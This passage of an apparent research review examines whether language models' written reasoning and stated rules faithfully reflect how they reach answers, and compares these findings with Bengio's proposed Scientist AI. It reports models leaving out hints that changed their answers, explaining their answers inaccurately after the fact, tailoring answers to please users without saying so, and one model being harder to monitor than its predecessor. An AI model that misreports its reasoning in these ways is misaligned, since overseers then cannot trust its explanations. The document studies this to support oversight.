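Xin tested a closely related claim, that answers depend on the written steps when the steps are necessary. In Xin's puzzle, four boxes contain the letters A to D, and the model follows a list of swaps, writing down the contents of the boxes after each one. If the boxes start as A, B, C, D and the first swap exchanges boxes 1 and 2, the correct line is B, A, C, D. Xin replaces it with a false line, such as C, A, B, D, and lets the model continue. If the next swap exchanges boxes 3 and 4, a model that relies on the false line will write C, A, D, B, while one that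 has kept track of the boxes without the text will write B, A, D, C.

Twelve of the models could do the puzzle reasonably well with written steps. Without written steps, they got 4.1% of puzzles with four or more swaps right, no better than random guessing (4.2%). The largest Qwen3 models (14 billion parameters) followed the false line 97% to 100% of the time. The smallest (0.6 billion) followed it 16% to 18% of the time, partly because they were bad at the puzzle. They followed it 39% to 44% of the time on problems where their own steps had been correct.

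Reliance on the text therefore grew with model size, whereas Lanham and colleagues had found that it usually shrank. The two results are compatible because a large model can answer a school science question without written steps, but none of Xin's models could follow four swaps that way. However, the puzzle is very artificial, and today's leading models are far larger. The most accurate Qwen3 model solved 58% of the two-swap problems without written steps, so a larger model might manage four swaps.

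In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found a similar contrast in two bigger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. They trained probes, small classifiers that read a network's internal activations, to predict the final answer while the model was still writing. On easy questions that mainly tested recall, the probes could predict the answer long before a monitor reading the text could. The model's activations already strongly indicated its answer, but it kept writing as if it were still deciding. On difficult science questions that took several steps, much more of the reasoning seemed genuine. Passages in which a model backtracked or had a sudden insight occurred almost only in responses where the probes' predictions shifted a lot, so these passages were usually genuine too.

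Decisions about actions can come early too. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, used a probe to predict whether a model would call an external tool, in some cases before it had written any reasoning. When they altered the activations to push the model towards the opposite decision, the decision reversed in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the benchmark, and the reasoning often justified the new decision.

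A probe's success doesn't prove that the model used the information it found. *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) reports that probes could identify a hinted answer from a model's activations when the reasoning never mentioned the hint, and also when the model had not chosen the hinted answer. The tool-calling result is stronger evidence of use because the researchers changed the activations and saw the decisions change.

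Training can produce a model that writes irrelevant reasoning and still gives correct answers. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) trained models on grade-school mathematics problems, each paired with the reasoning for a different problem. The models learned to write reasoning for other problems, but still answered 82% of problems correctly when the problems were similar to those in training. They solved nearly every problem that needed up to four operations, but accuracy fell to 30% at eleven operations and 20% at fifteen. We would expect this decline if irrelevant text is harmless only while a model can solve the problem without written steps.

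### Leaving out a cause and misreporting the reasoning

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to the usual reading of the hint experiments. Since a short explanation can't include everything, one that omits a hint may be incomplete without being false. In the planets example, the professor's suggestion may have led the model to consider how close Mercury is to the Sun, which may then have led it to answer Mercury. If so, the written reasoning would accurately describe the second half of the process.

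Researchers first repeated the hint test on three fairly small models. In at least 80% of the cases where a hint changed the answer, the reasoning did not mention it. They then ran other tests on these supposedly unfaithful chains of thought. Replacing the reasoning with dots changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% in one setting. In another test, they altered a model's weights to make it unlearn the content of a single reasoning step, then asked the question again without any reasoning. For one Llama model, this changed the answer in at least half of the cases they could test.

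Replacing the text tests whether the answer depends on what the model wrote, while unlearning tests whether the answer depends on the corresponding knowledge in the weights. A model can do well on one test and badly on the other, as the small Gemma model did in these experiments. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis that compares such measures, also finds that the two kinds of faithfulness are related but asymmetric.

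Zaman and Srivastava also measured how much of a hint's effect passes through the reasoning. Call the reasoning that the model writes without the hint "old" and the reasoning that it writes with the hint "new". For the planets, the calculation would be:

direct effect = P(Mercury | hint, old reasoning) − P(Mercury | no hint, old reasoning)

indirect effect = P(Mercury | no hint, new reasoning) − P(Mercury | no hint, old reasoning)

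Suppose the model gives Mercury a probability of 0.10 with no hint and the old reasoning. Adding the hint but keeping the old reasoning raises this to 0.35, a direct effect of 0.25. Using the new reasoning without the hint raises it to 0.30, an indirect effect of 0.20. In the experiments with a professor's hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three models on all three sets of questions, so the reasoning carried some of the hint's influence even though it never mentioned the hint. The direct effect was often about as large, so much of the hint's influence did not go through the reasoning.

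This is decent evidence that the reasoning influenced the answer. But Lanham and colleagues noted that chains of thought almost always end by stating the answer, so some of the indirect effect may come from the model repeating that statement.

A further experiment by Zaman and Srivastava is less convincing. They had the models answer each question many times and estimated the chance that at least one of several attempts would mention the hint. For Gemma and the professor's hint, this chance was close to 90% with 16 attempts, which they take as a sign that the model usually leaves the hint out for brevity. But if each attempt independently had only a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance of at least one mention in 16 attempts would be about 89% (1 − 0.87¹⁶). People normally read one chain of thought, so they would usually see no mention of the hint. For hints in metadata or visual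 marks, extra attempts hardly raised the chance of a mention in the three small models.

The objection is right that failing to mention a hint doesn't show that the rest of the reasoning is false. But the omission still misleads a supervisor who wants to know whether the professor's opinion changed the answer, even if the rest of the reasoning is true. Zaman and Srivastava accept that hint tests usefully measure what models report, and they don't claim that all chains of thought are faithful.

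### How much a written reason can tell a reader

Even when a model's written reasoning affects its answer, its later explanation may not mention that reasoning. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted text into models' reasoning, found that this changed their answers, and then asked the models to explain the changed answers. When the inserted text was an extreme hint, more than 90% of the explanations did not mention it. Researchers therefore need to test the reasoning a model writes before an answer separately from the explanation it writes afterwards.

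Newer models are not necessarily easier to supervise through their reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model's behaviour is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

Experiments show that a model's written reasons can affect its answers but may not fully explain them. Changing the reasons sometimes changes nearly every answer, but influences that the reasons don't mention can change answers too. Both can be true of the same answer. Suppose a model needs written steps to solve an algebra problem, but a user's hint leads it to choose one plausible reading of the problem over another. Damaging the steps would change the answer, which would show that the model relied on them, but the steps still might not mention the hint.

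A percentage from one study doesn't settle whether a model relied on its written reasons when answering a different question. There is stronger evidence that it did if the model can't answer without those reasons and its answers change appropriately when someone alters them. To find out whether something else also influenced the answer, a reader has to think of that factor and vary it too.

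## Where does the comparison with chain of thought break down?

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues contrasted the explanations of their proposed Scientist AI with the reasoning that OpenAI's o1 and o3 models write. Their design would force the explanations to have "internal coherence", measured by the probability that all the statements in an explanation are true together. In 2026, they likened the Explainer's proposals to chains of thought. How much of the evidence from language models applies to a Scientist AI depends on how similar the two are.

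Suppose a town that draws its water from a lake asks a Scientist AI for the probability of a toxic algal bloom next summer. The AI returns 0.60 and displays the hypothesis that phosphorus from fertiliser on nearby farms washes into the lake and feeds the algae.

### Where the words enter the computation

Each word a language model writes in its chain of thought becomes part of the input for the next word. Lanham and colleagues could therefore change a percentage in a model's reasoning and see the model use the false figure in its calculations.

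In the 2025 design, the phosphorus theory affects the network through training on simulated lakes, not while it answers. If the town deleted the theory from the display, or replaced it with one about sunspots, the answer would still be 0.60, even if the phosphorus theory had shaped every answer the network gives about lakes. An unchanged answer is at least weak evidence that the text of a chain of thought didn't matter, but it isn't evidence that the phosphorus theory didn't. To find out whether the theory mattered, developers would have to retrain the network without it.

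So these theories describe what happened while the network was answering less faithfully than a chain of thought does, though they may describe more faithfully how it learned to answer that way. Developers can record which theory produced each simulated lake, whereas ordinary training text, as Bengio and colleagues point out, doesn't come with the correct causal explanation attached. But while a chain of thought always exists before its answer, a recorded theory may be newer than the network. If the network finished training in March and the world model revised its theory in June, the display would show a theory that had no part in the prediction.

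Mediated answers bring back influence at run time, with a complication. Suppose the network gives "the spring will be wet" a probability of 0.5, and puts the chance of a bloom at 0.80 if it is and 0.40 if it isn't. It also gives "the farms will use more fertiliser than last year" a probability of 0.25, with chances of 0.90 and 0.50. The two mediated answers are:

0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.60

0.25 × 0.90 + 0.75 × 0.50 = 0.60

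The direct answer is also 0.60, because successful training makes the two routes agree. Deleting the whole trace would therefore leave the estimate unchanged, but fixing "the spring will be wet" as true would still raise it to 0.80. Deleting text is one of the main tests for chains of thought, and it becomes less informative as a Scientist AI improves, while fixing the truth of a statement remains informative.

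A real network would fall short of this, and on hard questions its direct answer would probably be worse than the mediated one. *Latent Coherence* (2026) examines whether frontier language models, which receive no such training, already give matching answers by the two routes when they have to infer the unstated fact from evidence in the prompt. It cites earlier findings that language models break simpler rules, such as that the probabilities of a claim and its denial add to one. If a system is built from such a model, the choice of trace could change the predicted number considerably.

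### What training favours

Training that rewards a language model for correct answers gives the same reward to every chain of thought that reaches the right answer, even if the reasoning is bad. A Scientist AI's theory is scored on how short it is and how well it fits the data. Scoring theories this way makes the phosphorus theory more likely to be worth believing, and so more likely to justify the prediction. But the score compares the theory with records of lakes, so it doesn't directly reward the theory for describing the network's computations.

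The preference for brevity can widen the gap between the displayed theory and the network. Suppose wind direction has a small effect on blooms. Stating it would add 40 bits to the theory and save 0.02 bits per recorded summer, or 10 bits over 500 summers. The theory that leaves out the wind is therefore favored by 30 bits, or about a billion to one. A network that also trains on the raw records has no such limit on length, so it may learn the wind effect, or a coincidence that looks like one, without either appearing in the displayed theory.

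The short explanations that the 2025 paper proposes for use at run time are more promising. Bengio and colleagues suggest training the system to look for ones that reduce the uncertainty of the particular prediction, not just coherent ones. Coherence alone is a poor goal because "the lake contains water" is almost certainly true and explains nothing. An explanation chosen for reducing uncertainty has to make some difference to the estimate, while a chain of thought rewarded only for its final answer doesn't have to.

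These advantages also depend on where the explanations come from. The 2025 paper suggests that language models may be good at writing hypotheses because people write so much about causes and justifications. But much of that writing is persuasion or after-the-fact justification. The 2026 rule against starting from a pretrained language model applies to the Predictor, so an Explainer built from such a model could bring back the habits of persuading and justifying after the fact.

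### One answer or many

A chain of thought only has to work for one question. When Arcuschin and colleagues reversed a question about an Indian river and an Argentine salt flat, Gemini replaced its argument about hemispheres with a different one.

The phosphorus theory can't be dropped so easily, because it affects the answers to many questions. It implies more blooms after wet springs, fewer in lakes without farms nearby, and fewer in this lake if the farms stop using fertiliser. Suppose the theory implies a 0.15 probability of a bloom in that last case, but the network gives 0.55. Then either the network isn't following the theory or the display has left something out.

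Blooms may continue after farmers give up fertiliser because phosphorus in the mud at the bottom of a lake can feed algae for years. But if adding this explanation to the theory takes 15 extra bits, it divides the theory's prior probability by 32,768, so the records have to support it. The explanation also implies that blooms should continue in other lakes where farmers gave up fertiliser. A language model can invent a new excuse for every question without either constraint.

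The 2026 design adds two constraints. First, the mechanism behind any future event must be the same as one that applied in the past, so a theory can't explain earlier blooms by phosphorus and forecast the next one by something else. Second, Bengio and colleagues note that factual claims limit one another in a way that reports don't. If two newspapers print opposite stories about the lake, the records of what they printed are both true, but the phosphorus level can't be both high and low.

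Scope therefore makes hypotheses more likely to be faithful than chains of thought, provided that training makes the network respect these constraints, which so far apply only to causal models on paper. Even if training doesn't do this, an auditor has many more chances to catch a hypothesis that doesn't drive predictions. She has fewer with the traces of the 2026 design, because the Explainer proposes new statements for each question and might mention phosphorus for one and wind for the next.

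### True of the lake or true of the network

When a model writes "I multiply 30% by 24%", a reader naturally takes this as a report of a step in its reasoning, whereas "Phosphorus feeds the algae" is a claim about algae. That claim could be true even if the network got its 0.60 from satellite photographs of green water, and the town could still reduce blooms by restricting fertiliser.

A network can also rely on a false hypothesis. Suppose it raises its estimate for lakes with many pleasure boats and states that boats stir up the algae. If ecologists then find that boats make no difference, the hypothesis is still a faithful account of how the network made its estimates, and the town has learned to distrust the estimates for lakes with many boats.

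This difference lets people test a hypothesis without knowing anything about the network, which is an advantage for science, but it doesn't make hypotheses more or less faithful. A town that measures high phosphorus may mistakenly take this as confirmation of the 0.60. Chains of thought also contain many claims about the world, so the contrast is one of degree. For example, Gemini's statement that "India is in the northern hemisphere" was true, but Gemini still abandoned the argument.

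### A number with no single reason

Suppose the system gives equal weight to the phosphorus theory, which puts the chance of a bloom at 0.90, and a theory about water temperature, which puts it at 0.30. The average is 0.60, which neither theory supports. It comes from combining two theories that disagree.

Any single displayed hypothesis is therefore less likely to be a faithful explanation than a chain of thought, which includes all the text the model wrote between the question and the answer. A full list with weights could be better than a chain of thought, because it gives each theory's contribution as a number, here 0.45 and 0.15, and nobody can divide an answer as precisely among the sentences of a chain of thought.

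The list covers only the theories that the search found. Bengio and colleagues compare the search to a visually impaired person looking for every mountain in the world with only an altimeter, who can never be sure of having found them all. They would start by giving the system all existing human theories. If the search still missed a good theory about lakes, that theory would have no weight in the average. But a network trained partly on real records could still learn the same pattern and use it without any stated reason.

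Averaging also makes deletion tests weaker. Suppose a mediated answer averages 20 rounds, ten at 0.90 and ten at 0.30. Removing one of the 0.90 rounds lowers the answer from 0.60 to about 0.58, while rerunning all 20 with fresh draws would typically change it by about 0.07. Deleting one round therefore changes the answer less than chance typically does, even though the 20 rounds together determine it completely.

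### A system with no reason to please

In LawZero's press release, Bengio describes most of today's AI as trained "to act like us, to imitate, to please". A model trained this way may tailor its answer to the user without disclosing it, as many seemed to do in the experiments by Gema and colleagues.

The 2026 design forbids any training signal that depends on what happens when people use the answers. This rule covers the training objective, the weight updates, and the choice of which saved version of the network to keep. If town officials would rather not hear that the farms are to blame, their displeasure cannot affect training. This removes one cause of unfaithfulness, so in this respect hypotheses should be more faithful than chains of thought.

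The protection has limits, which Bengio and colleagues illustrate with a number that moves up or down by one at each step. If the published forecast gives the number any probability from 0.25 to 0.75 of rising, that becomes the actual probability. A forecaster could say 0.75 whenever the number was below 5 and 0.25 whenever it was above. The number would then stay near 5, and every forecast would be accurate. The hypothesis "this number tends towards 5" would also be true, but only because of the forecasts.

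The paper's formal condition, consequence invariance, rules out this forecaster. It requires the forecasts to mirror each other when up and down are swapped, and steering towards 5 breaks that symmetry around zero. Steering towards zero does not, so the condition allows it, as the paper acknowledges. A network will almost certainly fail the condition when training begins, and lopsided errors can make it fail later too. The design therefore requires only that training treat a network and its mirror image alike, and the paper concedes that even this is hard to verify from outside.

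Even a disinterested system might be unable to report accurately how it reaches its answers. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers had no obvious reason to lie about why they chose a pair of stockings, but their explanations were still wrong. A Scientist AI could well be worse at this than a language model. The 2025 design deliberately gives it no built-in awareness of its own situation, and to prevent self-fulfilling forecasts, it may have to make predictions about an imagined world in which it doesn't exist. In that world, the question "did you use the phosphorus level?" has no sensible answer. In the actual world, the network could estimate the probability that it used the level, as it would for any other factual claim, but it would probably have very few records to learn from, and an estimate that reflected this might be close to 0.5.

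LawZero says its safety case addresses hidden goals and doesn't cover one-off honest mistakes. A system that sincerely misdescribed how it works would have no hidden goal.

### Which findings carry over

In both cases, a neural network does the computing, and the words express only part of what it has learned. Both can produce a fluent rationale for almost any answer. If the estimate for the lake had been 0.10, the display could have shown cold water and strong winds as the reasons. Consistency training limits this less than it might seem to, because a perfectly consistent network gives the same number with the wet-spring trace as with the fertiliser trace, and the Explainer selects which trace the town sees.

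Nobody has run the chain-of-thought experiments on a Scientist AI, so the judgements in the table are based on its design. "One-pass answers" are the normal answers in the 2025 design and the direct answers in the 2026 design.

| Finding about language models | One-pass answers | Mediated answers |
|---|---|---|
| Stated reasons omit things that changed the answer | Carries over | Carries over |
| Explanations written afterwards can misdescribe the process | Carries over | Carries over to any later explanation, but the trace comes before the answer |
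| Changing the written reasons can change the answer | Does not carry over | Carries over |
| On easy questions, the answer is often settled before the reasoning ends | Does not apply, as there is no written reasoning | Carries over |
| Answers depend most on written steps when the model can't do without them | Does not carry over | Carries over |

The most encouraging results therefore apply only to answers mediated by written reasoning. Xin's larger models followed a false line almost every time because they couldn't track the boxes without writing. A network that answers in one pass has no written line to follow, and if a question is too hard for one pass, its estimate will be worse or less certain. The discouraging result about omissions applies to one-pass answers too, because it requires only that a network take in more than the words express.

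The 2026 rule about claims might make one kind of omission rarer. If a question includes a professor's opinion, the trace would at least mention it, which many language models failed to do. The trace still might not show how much the professor's reputation affected the estimate, and the rule does nothing about influences that nobody has put into words, such as a pattern in the lake's temperature records.

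The percentages don't carry over to a Scientist AI, because they come from systems with different training. The finding that larger models often depend less on their reasoning doesn't carry over either, since a larger Scientist AI might use its extra capacity to represent its hypotheses better or to predict without them.

All of this assumes that developers train the network from scratch as planned. The short-term guardrail of 2025 would be an existing frontier model with further training, so nearly all the chain-of-thought findings would apply to it unless developers showed that this training had changed its behavior.

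## Do models that state a general rule follow it?

A general rule implies an answer for every case it covers, so researchers can check whether a model follows its rule by working out those answers and comparing them with the model's predictions. They have done this, or something close to it, in word puzzles, arithmetic, astronomy and biochemistry, but none of them tested a Scientist AI. In some of the experiments the network stated no rule, and the researchers had to infer one from its behaviour.

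### Three failures that look alike

Suppose a fruit grower asks an AI which cold nights will kill the buds on her cherry trees. The AI states the rule "buds die below −2 °C", and then makes a wrong prediction. At least three things could have happened:

- The rule is wrong about the world. Her buds survive down to −4 °C. The AI follows its rule on a night at −3 °C and predicts dead buds, but they live.
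- The AI applies the rule badly. The rule is right, but the forecast is 27 °F. The AI converts this to 0 °C, when it should be about −2.8 °C, and predicts live buds, but they die.
- The AI uses something other than its rule. The rule is right, but the AI goes by the date and predicts live buds on every night after 15 April. A late frost kills them.

The grower sees only a bad prediction in either case. Correcting a wrong rule will improve the predictions if the AI follows the rule, but not if it goes by the date.

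To find out what went wrong, she needs to know what happened, what the rule implies and what the AI predicted. If the prediction matches the rule but not what the buds did, the rule is wrong. If the prediction doesn't match the rule, she can give the AI the forecast in Celsius. That will remove any conversion mistakes, but it won't change the predictions of an AI that goes by the date.

Agreement between the predictions and the rule can also mislead her. Most freezing nights come early in spring, so the date and the rule might give the same answer on 90 nights out of 100. An AI that used only the date would agree with its stated rule on those 90 nights. She could tell that it wasn't using the rule only from the other ten, when its predictions would never agree with it.

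*Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (Sengupta, Marini and colleagues, 2026) describes a wrong rule found by earlier AI methods, that the phrase "I ask unanimous consent" in a speech to the US Congress pointed to a Republican speaker. The phrase is associated with whichever party holds the majority, so the effect reverses between sessions when the majority changes. The rule looked accurate because one party's majorities dominated the data. A model that followed it exactly would have predicted badly once the other party took the majority.

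### Good rules, badly applied

In *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling*, Qiu, Jiang and colleagues (2023) used four kinds of puzzle to test whether language models could work out a rule from a few examples and then use it. In one, MiniSCAN, made-up words stand for colours or for operations on them. For example, if "dax" meant red and "fep" meant "three times", "dax fep" would mean red, red, red. In the others, the models had to work out which objects switch on a machine, how one list of numbers turns into another, or how a pattern on a small grid changes.

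The model proposed up to five rules at a time. An ordinary computer program checked them against the examples, and the model revised the best one, for at most three rounds. The program then applied the final rule to new cases without access to the original examples. For lists and grids, a language model first translated the rule into code.

The researchers also had models answer the new cases directly, without stating a rule, and had them apply their own rules without the program. The table gives the percentage of individual answers that were correct.

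| Puzzle | GPT-4 answers directly | Program applies GPT-4's rules | Program applies Claude 2's rules | Claude 2 applies its own rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects and machine | 64 | 83 | 79 | 76 |
| Made-up words | 62 | 93 | 41 | 4 |
| Lists of numbers | 65 | 71 | 43 | 36 |
| Grids | 33 | 19 | 7 | 3 |

Claude 2's rules for the made-up words gave 41% correct answers when the program applied them and 4% when Claude 2 did. GPT-4's rules solved every new case in more than 80% of the made-up-word puzzles when the program applied them, but in almost none when GPT-4 did. The rules were the same both times, so wrong rules can't explain the drop. Prompting GPT-4 to reason step by step did not close the gap.

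The gap was small for the machine puzzle, where applying the rule only requires checking whether certain objects are present. It was largest for the made-up words, where one operation can contain another. This pattern looks like the result of mistakes in applying the rules, since we would expect more mistakes when there are more steps. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody should expect a language model to run a grammar as reliably as a program does.

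The grid results, however, suggest that GPT-4's direct answers did not come from its stated rules. GPT-4 got 33% of the grids right when it answered directly, compared with 19% when the program applied its rules. Direct answers based on the same rules should not have been more accurate. GPT-4 probably matched visual patterns that it didn't put into words, which is also the researchers' guess. Bad translations of the rules into code could explain some of the difference, although the researchers found that the programs often represented the rules faithfully.

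They also point out that GPT-4 answered 62% of the made-up-word cases correctly when asked for direct answers, but never got all ten new cases in a puzzle right. They take mismatches like this as a sign that the model reached some correct answers without the expected computation. But a model that knew the right rule and slipped at random on 38% of cases would get all ten right less than 1% of the time (0.62¹⁰ ≈ 0.008), so a score of zero in 100 puzzles is close to what random slips would produce.

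When a rule failed on an example, GPT-4 tended to add an exception instead of looking for a new rule. For example, it changed "remove the value 2" to "remove the value 6 if it is present, and otherwise remove the value 2". The second version fits the examples better but may be no closer to the truth. The preference for short theories in Bengio's designs is meant to discourage this kind of patching.

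### Newer models choosing experiments

In *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested five models much newer than GPT-4 and Claude 2: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7. The models chose experiments and received the results from tables of published data. The seven datasets included data on proteins, chemical reactions, catalysts and materials for solar cells.

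One dataset covered 4 bases, 12 ligands (molecules that attach to the catalyst), 4 solvents, 3 concentrations and 3 temperatures, or 1,728 possible experiments. A model chose five of these in each of ten rounds to try to find the best combination. Before each choice, it wrote its reasoning, which contained about seven clear hypotheses on average. A second model, GPT-5-mini, extracted the hypotheses and listed the values each one concerned, such as a particular ligand or temperature.

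The researchers then checked which of those values appeared in the experiments the model selected. They calculated a rate, with a 95% confidence interval, for every model under three versions of the prompt. The ranges below run from the lowest lower bound to the highest upper bound of those intervals.

| What the hypothesis said about a value | Share of such values that the model selected |
|---|---|
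| It is a strong candidate | 78–93% |
| It is worth exploring | 65–88% |
| It is a poor candidate | 8–26% |

The models therefore mostly followed their hypotheses. This hardly changed when the researchers replaced chemical names with generic labels, or disguised the task as a choice among things like cars and trees, so it didn't depend on the models' recall of the chemical literature.

Chance could produce some of these high rates, because a batch of five experiments includes many values. If a model picked five experiments at random, at least one would use a given temperature out of three 87% of the time (1 − (2/3)⁵), and a given ligand out of twelve 35% of the time. The large gap between how often batches included values the models recommended and values they warned against is better evidence that the models follow their rules, unless the warnings were mostly about components with many options.

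Akke and colleagues list several limits of their study. They recorded hypotheses only about single values, so a hypothesis like "this ligand works well, but only in that solvent" was recorded without its condition. GPT-5-mini often listed the same value as both recommended and warned against, so some selections that seemed to ignore a warning may be measurement errors. Many hypotheses were hard to classify, and the rates cover only the first five rounds. The researchers think comparisons between the three rates still hold.

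They also didn't change any hypothesis to see whether the selection changed, so the rates show agreement between what the models stated and what they did, but not whether the stated hypotheses influenced the selections during the run.

Agreement with the hypotheses didn't make the models good experimenters. None of the set-ups clearly beat the average of the ordinary statistical methods. In experiments on the protein TrpB, GPT-5.4 chose aromatic amino acids too often, although these amino acids gave worse results on average. The researchers linked this preference to the protein's name.

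Exploration was a more general weakness. The models mentioned it in 92% of their reasoning texts, and 94% of their exploratory hypotheses included at least one value that the models later selected. But when they had no statistical tool, the strength of their stated intention to explore was unrelated to how rare or new their selections were. They kept choosing combinations close to those listed in the prompt, and explicitly telling them to explore made no difference.

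Akke and colleagues call this a gap in competence, because the models tried to follow their own policy of exploring but did it badly. But when the researchers gave models a statistical tool and removed the list of past results from the prompt, the selections moved towards less certain regions and exploration matched the stated intentions better. The list had been influencing the selections in a way the models' stated plans didn't account for, so the result can also count as a case of using something other than the stated rule. The two failures were easy to separate in the fruit grower's AI, but in a real model one may cause the other.

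### Right answers by another route

A model can answer correctly without following the rule it states. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, gives an example. To study how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, they used a more readable stand-in network that imitated the model's internal computations.

The model used two routes at once to add the numbers. One roughly estimated the sum, and the other computed its last digit, which is 5 when the numbers end in 6 and 9. An estimate in the range 88 to 97 was then enough to give the answer, because 95 is the only number in that range that ends in 5. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and adding the tens.

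The schoolbook rule also gives 95 when applied correctly, so comparing the answer with the rule could not have shown that the model used a different method. A wrong answer might not have shown it either, since an answer of 85 could have come from failing to carry the 1 or from a poor estimate of the size. Lindsey and colleagues had to look inside the network. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition from human-written text but had to develop its own way of doing it.

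This example is a single sum in an older model, and the stand-in network may miss part of what the original does. The model also gave its explanation after the answer. If it had written out the carrying first, those steps might have affected the answer, as written steps did in several chain-of-thought experiments.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, studied a similar problem in astronomy. They trained a network on the simulated positions of planets in 10 million solar systems to predict where the planets would go next. On new solar systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit.

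Isaac Newton's law of gravity explains these orbits. The force between a planet and its sun is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them:

F ∝ m₁ × m₂ / r²

The network didn't output a law, so the researchers had to infer one. They trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet, then had a program search for a formula that fitted its predictions. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, none of which resembled Newton's. Three of them didn't include distance. To check that the search could find Newton's law, they also ran it on a model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, and the search recovered the law in every sample.

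Vafa and colleagues found something similar in the board game Othello. They trained networks on sequences of moves, then trained them further to reconstruct the board. Even when a reconstructed board was wrong, it often had exactly the same legal moves as the true one. The networks seemed to have kept little more information about the board than was needed to predict moves.

These tests show what a network learns easily with a little extra training, which may differ from what it uses for its original task. The orbit network might have used forces in a form that the extra training did not reveal.

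Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, argue that the original set-up made Newton's law very hard to learn. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and their network began training with no information about which bins were neighbours and never learned this accurately. Inside the network, a circular orbit became a fuzzy cloud of points, which gave no reliable distance for calculating a force.

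Liu's team gave their own networks continuous coordinates and added noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up. They also varied how many past positions the network received. When it received many, it fitted an ellipse to the path so far and continued the curve, much as the astronomer Johannes Kepler had described orbits as ellipses. Liu's team reports that when the network received only the most recent positions, it developed internal representations of force.

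A small calculation shows how hard it would be to distinguish the two from their predictions. Take a planet in a circular orbit of radius 1, in units where its speed is also 1. Its last two positions, 0.2 time units apart, were (0.9801, −0.1987) and (1, 0). A Newtonian network can estimate the next position from the force:

next = 2 × current − previous + acceleration × (time step)²

The acceleration points towards the sun and is (−1, 0), so the next position is about (0.9799, 0.1987). A Keplerian network continues the circle and gets (0.9801, 0.1987). The answers differ only in the fourth decimal place.

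The true statement "gravity weakens with the square of the distance" could accompany either network. If a second star passed nearby, the Newtonian network could in principle add the star's pull to its calculation, but the Keplerian network would keep extending an ellipse that the planet no longer followed. A reader who trusted the stated law would expect good predictions from both networks and would be wrong about the Keplerian one.

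Training a Scientist AI's network on cases simulated from Newton's law may therefore not be enough to make it predict with that law. In Liu's experiments, the result depended on how much of the past the network received as input. Bengio's training objective scores only the answers, so developers might have to choose such details deliberately, and in most fields they wouldn't know in advance which choices favour the right theory.

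### Describing what training taught

Models can also follow a rule they cannot state. In *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024) gave models strings of five words, labelled according to a simple rule such as "contains the word 'lizard'". The models had to label new strings and, in a separate test, state the rule.

A model could have labelled ordinary strings correctly by following a slightly different rule, so the researchers also used altered strings. For instance, if the rule required the word "paris", they might replace it with "parisian". The altered strings served the same purpose as the nights on which the date and the temperature conflict.

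For the three kinds of rule that each model handled best, GPT-4 labelled 93% of the altered strings correctly and stated the rule in its own words 72% of the time. GPT-3 labelled 90% correctly but stated the rule only 7% of the time. The researchers then trained GPT-3 until it labelled strings correctly more than 90% of the time for ten kinds of rule, but it stated the rule in none of the 200 instances they tried. Training it on correct explanations of other rules helped little, and it still never stated the rule for seven of the ten kinds.

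In a very simple case of unstated knowledge, GPT-3's behaviour closely fitted a rule that one short English sentence could express, but the model couldn't state it. An Explainer with the same weakness would leave out the rule that mattered, even though it was easy to put into words.

GPT-4's better score is harder to interpret because the labelled examples were in the prompt. GPT-4 could have worked out the rule from them, as a person would, but labelled new strings in some other way. Sherburn and colleagues accept this and call a high score necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation. They also note that even perfect labels can't rule out odd alternatives, such as a rule that accepts either "lizard" or a nonsense word that never appeared.

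Johannes Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, removed the examples from the prompt and instead trained GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on scattered facts that together implied something the training text never stated. In one experiment, the facts were distances between known cities and a city identified only by a code number. After training, the model could say that the city was Paris and answer other questions about it. In another experiment, the model was trained on input-output pairs from an unknown function, and could then write out the function's definition and calculate its inverse.

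The models did this without first writing any reasoning and with no examples in the prompt, so they must have drawn on what training had stored in their weights. This is good evidence that a network can state a regularity it has learned only from cases. The models sometimes failed, and smaller ones were especially unreliable when the hidden structure was complex.

Later experiments extended this to the models' own behaviour. In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to choose risky options in economic decisions, using data that never described the choices as risky. The models then described themselves as inclined to take risks. In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), Dillon Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to give particular weights to the features of things such as flats, loans and holidays when choosing between them. The models could report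 those weights fairly accurately. Training them to report weights made the reports more accurate, including for choices that this training didn't cover.

These results are more encouraging for a Scientist AI than those for GPT-3. If training a model to report on some of its decisions also improves its reports on others, developers might be able to train an Explainer the same way. But a model could store "I take risks" separately from whatever makes it choose the risky option, so even an accurate report doesn't show that the reported rule produced the decision.

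Plunkett's team could check the reports because they had chosen the weights themselves. The fruit grower doesn't know what weights her AI uses. If it reported that temperature counted for 80% of its prediction and the date for 20%, she would have to vary each one and see how the prediction changed to find out whether that was true.

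## Does the prediction change when the hypothesis is changed?

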